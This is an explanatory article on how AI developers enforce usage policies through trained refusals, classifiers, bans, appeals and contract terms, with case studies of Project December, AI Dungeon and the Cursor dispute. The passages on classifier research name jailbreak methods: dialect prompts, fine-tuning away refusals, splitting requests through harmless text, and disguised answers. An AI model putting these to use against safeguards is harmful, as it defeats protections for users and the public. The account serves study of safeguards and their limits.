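# Enforcing an AI developer's usage policies and classifiers on systems it does not control

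## What is being enforced, and where does the developer's control end?

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, publish rules about what people may do with them. These rules typically ban malware, harassment, fraud, sexual material involving children and a few dozen other things. The companies also build software that looks for violations. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can act on what the software finds by refusing the request, warning the user or closing the account.

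Models also run on machines that their developers do not own. Cloud companies sell access to other firms' models. Some customers run a model inside a network that the developer cannot reach. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released models that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. How far a developer's rules still hold in these places depends partly on technology and partly on contracts, statutes and bargaining power.

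### Rules, weights and verdicts

A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the program's outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and train it further to change how it behaves. The models discussed here are mainly foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.

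A usage policy, which many companies call an acceptable-use policy, is the developer's written list of permitted and forbidden uses. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) found that developers put this list in a standalone document, in their terms of service, or in the licence that accompanies a model. Terms and licences are meant to bind the user, though a court might not enforce them. A model card, the information sheet that developers publish with a model, may list uses as "out of scope", but it is not meant to bind users, and people who download the model do not promise to avoid those uses.

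A usage policy governs people, so for software to apply the policy, a developer has to turn it into something that operates on text or images, either inside the model or around it.

The developer enforces its policies inside the model through training. In an example Klyman quotes, OpenAI reduced the erotic content in GPT-4's training data and then trained the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice. A common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answers they rated well more likely. The tendency to refuse is then stored in the weights, so it remains when they are copied to another machine.

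The developer can place a classifier around the model. This is a separate program, often itself a model, that labels inputs, outputs or patterns of use as allowed or forbidden. The label or score it returns for one item is its verdict. A verdict has no effect until other software withholds the answer or an employee looks at the account, and somebody has to choose the score at which either happens. All of this is set up around the server and is not part of the model's weights, so a person who copies the weights gets none of it. A company that serves the model from its own machines has a classifier only if it installs one.

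The developer can also repair a classifier on its own servers more easily than a trained refusal. It can replace the classifier without changing the model, but to change a trained refusal it has to retrain the model and then get everyone who holds a copy to switch to the new one.

Neither method is secure. Klyman cites experiments in which researchers got past a model's safeguards by writing prompts in uncommon dialects or appealing to authority. In other experiments he cites, further training through the developer's API (the interface through which customers send requests to a model) removed the trained refusals. Someone who has the weights can do the same training with no one monitoring it. Classifiers miss some forbidden requests and flag some permitted ones, and because forbidden requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more permitted requests than forbidden ones.

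What the software enforces also differs from what the policy forbids. Developers train models to be polite without forbidding users to produce rude text. Many policy rules, meanwhile, concern what happens after an answer leaves the server. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, barred customers from automatically posting its models' text to any public site where more than 100 people might see it. Sixteen of the 30 developers in Klyman's study barred customers from using their models to build a competing service. A classifier applied to a single answer cannot detect where the customer will post it or what the customer is building. To enforce such rules, even on its own servers, a developer has to rely on patterns across many requests, outside reports, or the customer's word.

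### Six arrangements and four questions

The developer has less control the further the model moves from the developer's own machines. Most cases fit one of six arrangements, listed here roughly from most to least control.

1. The developer's own app. A person types into ChatGPT or Claude, and the developer runs the account system, the interface and the model.
2. The developer's API. A business connects its own software to the model, which still runs on the developer's servers. The people at the far end are the business's customers, and the developer may never learn who they are.
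3. A partner cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to other firms' models through their cloud services, and the customer signs up with the cloud company.
4. A closed network. A copy of the model runs on infrastructure that the customer controls and that the developer cannot see into or reach remotely. The German developer Aleph Alpha was already supplying weights for customers to run on their own premises in 2024, which is the usual first step towards such an arrangement.
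5. An open-weight release. The developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, often under a licence that contains a usage policy.
6. An unrelated system. This is another company's model, or a website or platform with which the developer has no dealings. The operator holds no weights from the developer and has signed nothing. It may still choose to use what the developer has published, such as the text of its policy or a classifier released for others to run.

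One company can work under several of these arrangements at once, with different rules in each. According to Klyman's tables, in April 2024 the French developer Mistral restricted how its API could be used, while anyone could download its Mixtral 8x7B model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no use restrictions.

Four questions help show what the developer controls in each arrangement. Who sees the traffic (the prompts and answers)? Who, if anyone, runs the classifier? Who can retrain it, change the score at which it triggers, or switch it off? Who can sanction a user who breaks a rule, with anything from a warning to a closed account or a lawsuit?

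In practice, a developer can have some of these powers without the others. It may have the right to cut off a customer but no way of finding out that the customer has done anything wrong. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, acknowledged that they lack information from the firms deploying their models about how heavily people use them and for what.

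### Four meanings of "compel"

People who ask whether a developer can compel others to follow its rules may have any of four things in mind.

The most literal form of enforcement is technical blocking. The server withholds the answer, so the forbidden act does not happen, or at least not with that model. Blocking needs neither the user's agreement nor a court, but it works only where the developer, or someone acting for it, controls the machine.

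Under a contractual duty, the other party promises to follow the policy, run a filter, or impose the same terms on its own customers. If it breaks that promise, the developer has whatever remedies the contract and the courts allow, usually only against the party that signed. Contracts can also settle who pays for misuse without doing much to stop it. Klyman points out that Meta's Llama licences require users to indemnify Meta, which means covering its losses if a third party brings a claim over their use of the model.

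Only the state can create a legal duty, though a developer can lobby for one or write a policy that a legislature later borrows. China's interim measures on generative AI, adopted in 2023, require providers to act against illegal use by warning users, limiting functions or suspending service. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to the regulator and to firms that build on the models. Klyman read the Act in 2024 as not requiring developers to enforce those policies.

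Commercial pressure involves no duty. A developer can reserve its best models, prices or support for firms that cooperate, and a large customer can refuse to buy from a supplier that filters nothing. Commercial pressure can also work against the rules. Klyman suggests that cautious corporate lawyers may steer their clients towards models without use restrictions, which gives developers seeking customers a reason to write fewer restrictions.

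### What developers forbid, and what they disclose about enforcement

Klyman's study is now dated, but it shows how much developers' rules varied. He read the policies of 30 developers line by line, as they stood in April 2024, and recorded which of 127 categories of forbidden use each one covered. Anthropic's policy covered 69 categories, OpenAI's and Cohere's covered 46 each, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates covered only 6. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, child harm (including sexual abuse material) in 21, and weapons in 7.

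Klyman put two rules in the same category only if their wording was nearly identical, so some of the 127 categories differ more in phrasing than in substance. All 30 policies also banned illegal content in general terms, so a developer that did not mention child abuse material still did not permit it.

He also measured agreement between each pair of policies as the share of the 127 categories that both banned or both left out. Amazon's cloud then offered models from Anthropic and six other developers, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60% of categories. This is partly because Anthropic had the longest list and the measure counts categories that both policies leave out as agreement. Even so, a company hosting all seven developers' models would have had several substantially different sets of rules to apply.

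The 12 open-weight developers among the 30 banned slightly more uses on average than the others: 24.5 against 20. One explanation Klyman offers is that a ban has little downside for a developer that cannot enforce it against individual users. This is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly because the gap is small relative to the variation within each group (standard deviations of 13.5 and 15.1). Klyman also gives two other possible causes: many open-weight developers use standard licences that already include a long list of banned uses, and many others have no policy and so were not counted in the average.

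There was much less to study about enforcement itself. Klyman's blog post, also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, takes its figures from the first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), an annual scorecard in which academic researchers grade AI companies on what they disclose. All ten companies in that edition published their permitted and forbidden uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced the policy, and only two gave users any justification when taking action against them.

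The third edition appeared in December 2025 and covers 13 companies, judged on the flagship models they had in May of that year. The average score was 41 out of 100, 17 points lower than the year before, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers had made several criteria stricter, so the drop overstates the change in companies' behaviour. But the share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers approached them also fell, from 74% to 30%.

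Five of the 100 yes-or-no indicators concern usage policies. They cover who may use the model, what they may use it for, how the company enforces the policy, whether it publishes statistics on enforcement, and whether the rules vary by region. Wan and colleagues dropped the earlier questions about justifying sanctions and hearing appeals, so nobody can compare the new results directly with the 2023 figures of three in ten and two in ten.

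The companies averaged 69% on these five indicators, one of the better results in the index. That average is raised by two points that every company earned, for stating who may use its model and for what. On the other three indicators, the 13 companies together earned 19 of 39 possible points. Anthropic earned all three points and Meta earned none. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned one each, so none of those six can have earned the points for both the process of enforcement and the statistics.

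OpenAI disclosed less about its enforcement in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024 it pointed the researchers to a description of human reviewers working alongside automated classifiers, with warnings, temporary suspensions and bans for users who repeatedly broke the rules, and investigations of unusual API traffic. For 2025, Wan and colleagues compared this with a passage from the system card (a safety document published with a model) for o3. That passage mentions only that the model can refuse to call the image generator when a prompt may violate policy. The comparison covers only what OpenAI disclosed, so the company may have kept every part of the older system running.

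The same limit applies to the companies with good scores. Anthropic's full marks mean it described a process and published some numbers. Enforcement figures count the violations a company acted on, and an outsider cannot tell from them how many its classifiers missed.

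## How does a developer enforce its rules on systems it runs?

A developer can see the traffic on its own servers, run and change the classifier, and close users' accounts. Anthropic uses all of these powers on Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers with some safeguards lifted to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The public model therefore has abilities that Anthropic does not want the public to use, and the software around the model has to block access to them.

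### One request to Claude Fable 5

Enforcement starts before the user types anything. Every request comes from an account or, for businesses, carries an API key that identifies the customer. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as one ground for a ban. Anthropic also caps how quickly each customer can send requests, which slows down anyone who wants to try thousands of variations on a forbidden prompt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of methods for governing AI models while they run, gives the cap as 50 requests a minute on the lowest API tier and 4,000 on Tier 4.

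Classifiers then check the request. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), written for API customers, lists what they covered at launch: offensive cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract the model's summarized reasoning. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* also lists a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

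If the request passes, the model begins to answer. It may still decline because of its training. The classifiers keep checking while the model writes and can stop an answer partway through.

When a classifier fires in one of Anthropic's own apps, the app by default sends the request to a less capable model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and the conversation stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also block the request. On the API, customers get a refusal unless they have set up this fallback in the request. If they have set it up and the classifier blocks an answer partway through, Opus 4.8 continues from where Fable 5 stopped.

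Rerouting makes false alarms less disruptive. A student whose harmless question about cells is flagged gets an answer from a slightly weaker model instead of a refusal, so Anthropic can tolerate a classifier that flags too much. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic reported at launch that fallback to the weaker model happened in under 5% of sessions across all topics, a figure repeated in Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

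In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5, and blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Professional biologists still cannot use Fable 5 for this work, even for honest purposes.

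Anthropic also now charges for some requests that a classifier blocks before the model produces any output. At launch, it charged for none of these. The charge applies to requests blocked in biology, frontier model development and distillation (using one model's outputs to train another). Anthropic says it wants to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. People who probe the classifiers in these areas now pay for each blocked attempt, as do users whose requests are blocked by mistake.

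### How Anthropic builds its classifiers, and how well they work

Anthropic calls the rules it rewrote in August the classifier's constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts with one list of restricted content and one of permitted content. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training then writes example requests and answers for both lists. Other software translates, paraphrases and disguises the examples the way attackers do.

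The researchers train two classifiers on the results. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the server stops the answer.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of this system, and the best-known results come from different versions. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every forbidden question in a field. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody submitted a method that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary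 traffic, which made it useless as a product.

The second version was far more practical. It covered only chemical weapons, and the researchers tested it on automatically generated attacks that they had kept out of the training data. The model refused over 95% of these attacks with the classifiers, and 14% with only its trained refusals. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the research, notes that this increase is not statistically significant.

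The human attackers did not target this cheaper version, so the 95% measures its performance against attacks the researchers assembled themselves. People who study a particular system may do better. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text, or they could get the model to disguise its answer so that a classifier reading only the answer would not recognise it. Two such attacks also reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other, so an attacker who gets past the classifier may receive bad advice. But the gap between the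 two results suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the prompt classifier with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. In its first form this cost about 50% more to run than the old pair, so they looked for a cheaper way to screen most traffic. Their final system starts with a probe, a simple formula that turns numbers the model already computes while writing into a score for harmfulness. The probe checks every exchange at almost no extra cost. When its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

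final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe needs access to the model's internal computations, so only someone who runs the model can use it, not a customer who receives only answers through an API.

The researchers ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues found that a version of the older system refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the improvement is smaller than the 2025 figure of 0.38% suggests. Most of the gain is in computing power, since the new classifiers need about 3.5% as much as the old ones. Anthropic puts the extra computing needed to run them at about 1%.

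The new system also resisted human attackers better. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. A vulnerability counted as serious if it drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. No attack on the new system worked on all eight, whereas four of the 13 against the previous generation did. But one success is too few to give a precise rate, and expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, with considerable effort and automated tools. These figures come from Anthropic's own researchers and concern a narrow set of weapons topics, so they are weak evidence of how well a classifier would detect fraud or harassment.

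### Why most flags can be wrong

Forbidden requests are rare, so most of a classifier's flags can be false even if its error rates are low. Suppose users send 10 million requests and 1 in 100,000 is forbidden, or 100 in total. A classifier that catches 95% of the forbidden requests flags 95 of them. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless requests, that adds about 10,000 false flags. Only 95 of the roughly 10,100 flags are correct, or just under 1%.

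In the general formula, p is the share of requests that are forbidden, r is the share of forbidden requests that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it flags.

share of flags that are right = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

When forbidden requests are this rare, catching more of them hardly changes the share of flags that are right. A classifier that caught all 100 would still be right in only about 1% of its flags. Reducing false flags helps much more. If the classifier flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless requests, about half its flags would be right.

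The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of 1 forbidden request in 100,000. If 1 request in 1,000 were forbidden, about half of the original classifier's flags would also be correct. This is a good reason to look harder at accounts already under suspicion, where forbidden requests are probably more common.

A developer's response to a flag should depend on how much harm the response would do if the flag were wrong. Sending a biology question to Opus 5 because of one flag does little harm. But if the developer in the example closed accounts because of single flags, it would do so over more than 100 harmless requests for every forbidden one. Somebody has to check the flags before the developer closes an account, and at five minutes each, checking all 10,100 would take one person more than 800 hours.

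Developers can reduce that work by looking at patterns across many requests. If false flags fell at random, fewer than 1 in 6,000 harmless users who each sent 100 requests would get three or more. In practice, they aren't random, because some people's legitimate work repeatedly triggers the same classifier. A toxicologist may trigger it every day, and her account will look more suspicious the more she works. A reviewer has to read her requests to tell her apart from someone who intends to poison people.

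A reviewer can judge whether a classifier was right to flag a conversation only if the developer has kept the text. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, everyone who uses Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Opus 5 is compatible with zero data retention, under which the developer discards prompts and answers once it has processed a request. When a model runs on a partner's cloud, the developer and the cloud company also have to agree on who keeps the text.

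Stored traffic also lets investigators find misuse that no single request reveals. Gülen (2025), in *This is the kind of request that gets you banned by OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI banned several ChatGPT accounts it linked to suspected Chinese government entities. The users had asked for proposals for monitoring social media. A marketing firm might send a similar request, so the customer's identity matters as much as the wording.

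To find known images of child sexual abuse, developers compare a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file, called a hash, with the fingerprints of images that people have already confirmed as illegal. A match leaves much less room for error than a classifier's estimate. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such material, between January and June 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for previously unknown images produced 2,018.

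### Bans and appeals

When Anthropic concludes that a user has broken its rules, it may warn the user, suspend the account or close it. The company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. If the two counts cover roughly the same cases, about 11% of appeals succeeded.

In 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the second half of 2025, and appeals were about three times as likely to succeed. It banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. No AI Lockout, a campaign site that draws on the company's data, lists 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans for those six months, or about 3%. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that 1,500 of 36,000 appeals succeeded in the second half of 2024, or about 4%.

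Possible explanations are that Anthropic began to ban accounts on weaker evidence, began to review appeals more generously, or made one large batch of mistakes that it later reversed. The totals don't show which is correct. They also combine bans for misusing the model with bans for breaking Anthropic's rules on supported regions, so a rise in bans may have little to do with dangerous requests.

Appeals also don't show what share of bans were wrong. Overturned bans equaled about 0.4% of all bans in early 2026, but only about 3% of bans were appealed. Someone who opened 100 accounts to send spam has little reason to appeal, and an innocent person may just switch to another company's model. To estimate the error rate, Anthropic would have to review a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed.

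The headline figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page are 126,597 child-safety reports and 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026. Neither figure shows how many accounts OpenAI closed or restored. OpenAI's 2024 report under the European Union's Digital Services Act does cover ChatGPT accounts terminated for content violations, but its disclosures follow an EU template and are hard to compare with Anthropic's totals.

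A developer can also make many mistakes at once. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, someone replying to a suspended user refers to a "mass suspension event" on July 5, 2026, which OpenAI's status updates had marked as resolved. They add that accounts still suspended probably need individual review. A forum thread is weak evidence about how many people lost access or why, but it does show why an appeals process must handle sudden surges as well as a steady flow of complaints.

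### Which mechanisms are in use

Several companies already have most of the tools for enforcing rules on a model they host. Ansari examined documentation as of May 2026, covering Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI in detail and Amazon Bedrock more briefly. He rated 20 mechanisms for governing models while they run and judged that 15 use technology already in commercial use. The table gives his ratings for monitoring, which records what a model and its users do, and for enforcement, which limits what they can do.

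| Mechanism | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring** | | |
| Usage accounting | Counts the tokens in each request and answer | In use |
| Reasoning and cache accounting | Separates computing spent on hidden reasoning from computing saved by reuse | In use |
| Regional monitoring | Records which region handled a request | In use |
| Identity and request tracing | Links requests to a customer | In use |
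| Workload classification | Infers the type of task from which parts of a model are active | Two to three years away |
| Energy and cost monitoring | Measures the power and cost of each request for use by regulators | Speculative |
| **Enforcement** | | |
| Access control | Limits which customers can use a model | In use |
| Output filtering | Blocks or changes forbidden answers | In use |
| Regional limits | Restrict where a model runs or who can reach it | In use |
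| Rate limits | Cap how much each customer can send | In use |
| Permissions for agents | Limit the actions a model can take with other software | In use |
| Tool sandboxing | Isolates the programs a model runs | In use |
| Off-switch | Suspends a customer or withdraws a model | In use |

A mechanism counts as "in use" if at least one major provider runs the underlying technology commercially, even if the mechanism has large gaps. Sandboxing qualifies, although only OpenAI offered a ready-made sandbox as part of its own service and the other providers mostly left customers to build one. The ratings also involve judgement. A second person rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

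The larger gaps are in verification, which would let outsiders check a provider's account of what it does. Ansari counts four of seven verification mechanisms as in use, but some of these, such as developers' reports on their own tests, still depend on trusting the company. Mathematical proofs that a specific model produced an answer remain too slow for large models, and no provider offers hardware certificates that would serve a similar purpose. It would therefore be much easier for a regulator to require Anthropic to run a classifier than to confirm from outside that the classifier had been running all year.

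Ansari rated 13 of the 20 mechanisms as adequate against users with few resources, but only three as adequate against users with the resources of a state. He rated none as adequate and 17 as inadequate against a state-level organisation that runs the model itself. Almost all of the mechanisms depend on the cooperation of whoever operates the servers.

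## What can a developer demand of businesses that build on its API?

A developer can block individual answers on its API, but it has no direct relationship with the people who use a business's product. Those people sign up with the business and may not know whose model it uses.

Suppose 10,000 students use a tutoring app and one of them asks how to make a nerve agent. The developer's classifier can block the answer, but every student's requests arrive under the tutoring company's API key, so the only account the developer can close is the company's. Closing it would cut off 9,999 students who did nothing wrong. If the developer wants the student who asked to be warned or banned, it has to get the company to do it.

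### What developers can ask for

A developer can require a business to impose certain rules on its own users or customers, through what is called a flow-down term. If the developer forbids harassment, a tutoring company that builds on its API has to forbid it too, and a student who harasses someone breaks a promise to the company. The developer has no contract with the student, so it can act only against the company, for example for ignoring complaints. If the company sells its app to schools and the schools give it to students, the rule has to pass through another contract, and the developer depends on one more organisation to notice violations and act on them.

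A developer can't tell from a flow-down term whether anyone is following the rule. It may therefore also require the business to moderate conversations by running a filter, keeping records or having employees review the conversations a filter flags. The business often knows things that a single request doesn't reveal, such as a user's age or whether other people have complained about them. But moderation costs money, and users may object to strangers reading their conversations.

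Under use-case approval, the developer asks what a business plans to build and decides whether to allow it. This can stop a harmful product before anyone uses it. But the developer is approving only a description, and the business can change the product after approval.

Identity checks tie an account to a real person or a registered company, which makes it harder for a banned customer to come back under another name. They also help enforce regional bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that the company does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic can enforce the first part fairly easily by checking where requests come from, but to enforce the second it has to find out who owns the customer.

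Developers can also run verified-user programmes, which give people who prove who they are and what they do a model with looser safeguards. Anthropic's offer of Claude Mythos 5 to selected cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers is an example. A security analyst and a criminal may send the same request about the same malware. Checking the analyst's employer helps the developer tell them apart, and the analyst also has something to lose if she breaks the rules.

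Special access gives people a reason to lie. Anthropic found that people most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and startups, and it tightened verification for all three. These people may have wanted free credits more than looser safeguards, but a developer has to check applicants' claims either way.

The largest customers often negotiate their own terms. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that with large partners "we typically rely on custom contracts to ensure compliance". Outsiders usually can't read these contracts, so the published terms may not show what a developer demands of its largest customers.

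All of these demands depend on the developer's threat to stop supplying the model. Several disputes show what happens when a developer makes that threat.

### Project December

In 2021, the game designer Jason Rohrer refused to monitor his users' conversations for OpenAI and lost access to its model. His website, Project December, let people talk to chatbots that ran on GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful language model. A user wrote a short description of a character and one line of sample dialogue, and the model played the character. Rohrer's own main character was a friendly companion called Samantha. One user created a simulation of his fiancée, who had died in 2012.

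Rohrer had started the project with a borrowed beta-testing credential. He told the podcast DevNews, in an interview that CodeNewbie republished, that the project had been possible "only by virtue of flying under OpenAI's radar". In July 2021, the *San Francisco Chronicle* published an article about the man and his simulated fiancée, which brought the site a lot of attention, and Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. According to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), OpenAI raised concerns within days of the *Chronicle* article that people could create racist or overtly sexual chatbots.

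OpenAI told Rohrer to change the project or close it. By his account, it wanted him to record and monitor all conversations and flag some of them. It worried that people would act on a chatbot's advice, for example to kill themselves or to vote for a particular candidate.

Rohrer refused, arguing that his users were consenting adults and that talking to a chatbot was "the most private conversation you can have" because no other person was involved. He also thought the idea that chatbots could be dangerous was laughable. His privacy argument is a serious objection to monitoring, since people told these characters things they might not have told anyone else. But the same privacy meant that nobody would notice if a chatbot encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts.

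OpenAI then cut off Rohrer's access to GPT-3. On September 1, he posted the email on Twitter and called it Samantha's "death sentence". Ten days later, in a tweet that Gadgets 360 (2021) reproduced, he claimed that OpenAI was searching all prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any account that matched. He is the only source for this claim, but it is technically plausible because every prompt passes through OpenAI's servers. Such a search would let the company catch someone who tried to rebuild a banned product under another account.

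Most of this account comes from Rohrer. OpenAI did not respond when the technology site The Register asked for comment, so we don't have its explanation of what it demanded and why. But it is clear enough that OpenAI made a demand, Rohrer refused, and he lost access.

OpenAI could not make Rohrer install the monitoring. He had written the software that turned a text-completion model into a conversation partner, and it ran on his site. The site already offered GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that he could run without OpenAI's permission. He had also connected the site to GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. When OpenAI ended his access to GPT-3, the chatbot Samantha continued on weaker models.

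OpenAI then had less control over Project December than before, because the conversations it had wanted someone to monitor were now taking place on models whose traffic it couldn't see. Futurism reported that Rohrer eventually decided to shut Samantha down. If he did so because the weaker models made her less convincing, the cut-off indirectly led to a shutdown that OpenAI could not have ordered.

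### AI Dungeon

A few months earlier, Latitude, another OpenAI customer, had accepted a similar demand. Latitude runs AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a model continues the story after each move the player makes. OpenAI had used the game in its marketing to show what its technology could do. In 2021, it emerged that some players' stories depicted the sexual abuse of children.

OpenAI and Latitude describe the discovery differently. In OpenAI's account, given in a copy of WIRED's report in the AI Incident Database, a new monitoring system found the stories and OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude writes that it learned that players were publishing such stories and that it started the conversation with OpenAI. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI could see what players typed and Latitude could see what they published.

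OpenAI changed its content policy to forbid this material. Latitude agreed with the ban but disagreed with OpenAI over how to enforce it. Latitude says its options were to build its own filters very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. OpenAI was Latitude's only supplier of language models, and Latitude writes that "the risk of getting shut down was real."

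Latitude built its own filter in a hurry, and it flagged so many harmless stories that even players who understood the rules had trouble playing. The first version also banned players automatically, some of them by mistake. To stay within OpenAI's requirements, Latitude's moderators read players' stories, including ones the players had thought were private. Players objected, and Latitude ended this manual review in August 2021.

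Latitude banned some players for text the game had written. It had trained its version of the model further on a collection of stories, which players discovered contained unsafe material. Latitude removed that material and trained a new model, but then found that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from unsafe data, so the game could produce forbidden text on its own. This account comes from an apology to players, so Latitude has a reason to share the blame with OpenAI. It still shows a weakness in making customers enforce the rules. A customer that sees only the finished story may punish the wrong person, and the developer can demand enforcement without fixing its own part of the problem.

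### How dependence strengthens the threat

A customer will usually give in if losing the model would be worse for it than complying. Losing the model does more harm when the alternatives are much worse, or when the customer would have to rebuild its product to use them. Latitude had one supplier and a game full of paying players, so adding a rushed filter was better for it than losing the game. Rohrer ran his site alone, already had other models connected, and cared more about his users' privacy than about keeping GPT-3.

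The threat also gives customers a reason to depend less on the developer. Latitude later changed its main supplier and redesigned its systems so that it no longer relies on a single company. It now says that no human moderates unpublished stories. OpenAI could get people to read those stories while Latitude needed its models, but it has no say over what Latitude does with another company's models.

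Developers can use the same power over political products. The makers of TUSK, a web browser marketed as supporting free speech, released GIPPR, a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology to answer from a conservative perspective. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI forces shutdown of conservative ChatGPT-powered AI bot, creator claims*, they say OpenAI forced them to shut it down about a month later and that this curtailed their free speech. This is one side's account, and it does not establish which rule OpenAI applied. The makers' complaint would be less serious if they could easily have moved the chatbot to an equally good model.

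### The Cursor dispute

In 2026, OpenAI decided to withdraw its models from a much more powerful customer, Cursor. Cursor is a popular code editor that lets programmers choose among models from several companies. On August 14, Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. SpaceX also owns xAI, which makes the Grok models and competes with OpenAI.

Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would end the contract. It proposed to cut off access on November 12 and said Cursor would get no new models before then. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership, and OpenAI says it gave the longest notice the contract provided for.

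OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rules. It also said it had a greater responsibility to control how customers used Astra, its most advanced model, which it was about to release.

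OpenAI also had commercial reasons. It sells its own coding tool, Codex, and the market research company IDC argued in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision turned access to models into "a competitive instrument". Musk had also sued OpenAI, and had lost in May. An outsider can't separate these motives, because a history of broken promises or being a competitor would each be enough to make a company an unwelcome customer.

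The cut-off would also have left a large gap. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by entering their own API keys and paying OpenAI's standard prices. Each programmer would then have been OpenAI's direct customer, so OpenAI could have banned them individually, but they would still have been using its models through SpaceX's editor.

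OpenAI extended access instead of cutting it off on November 12 and, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, set no new end date. On December 2, the companies announced a new agreement. The editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra models that OpenAI had refused to supply in August.

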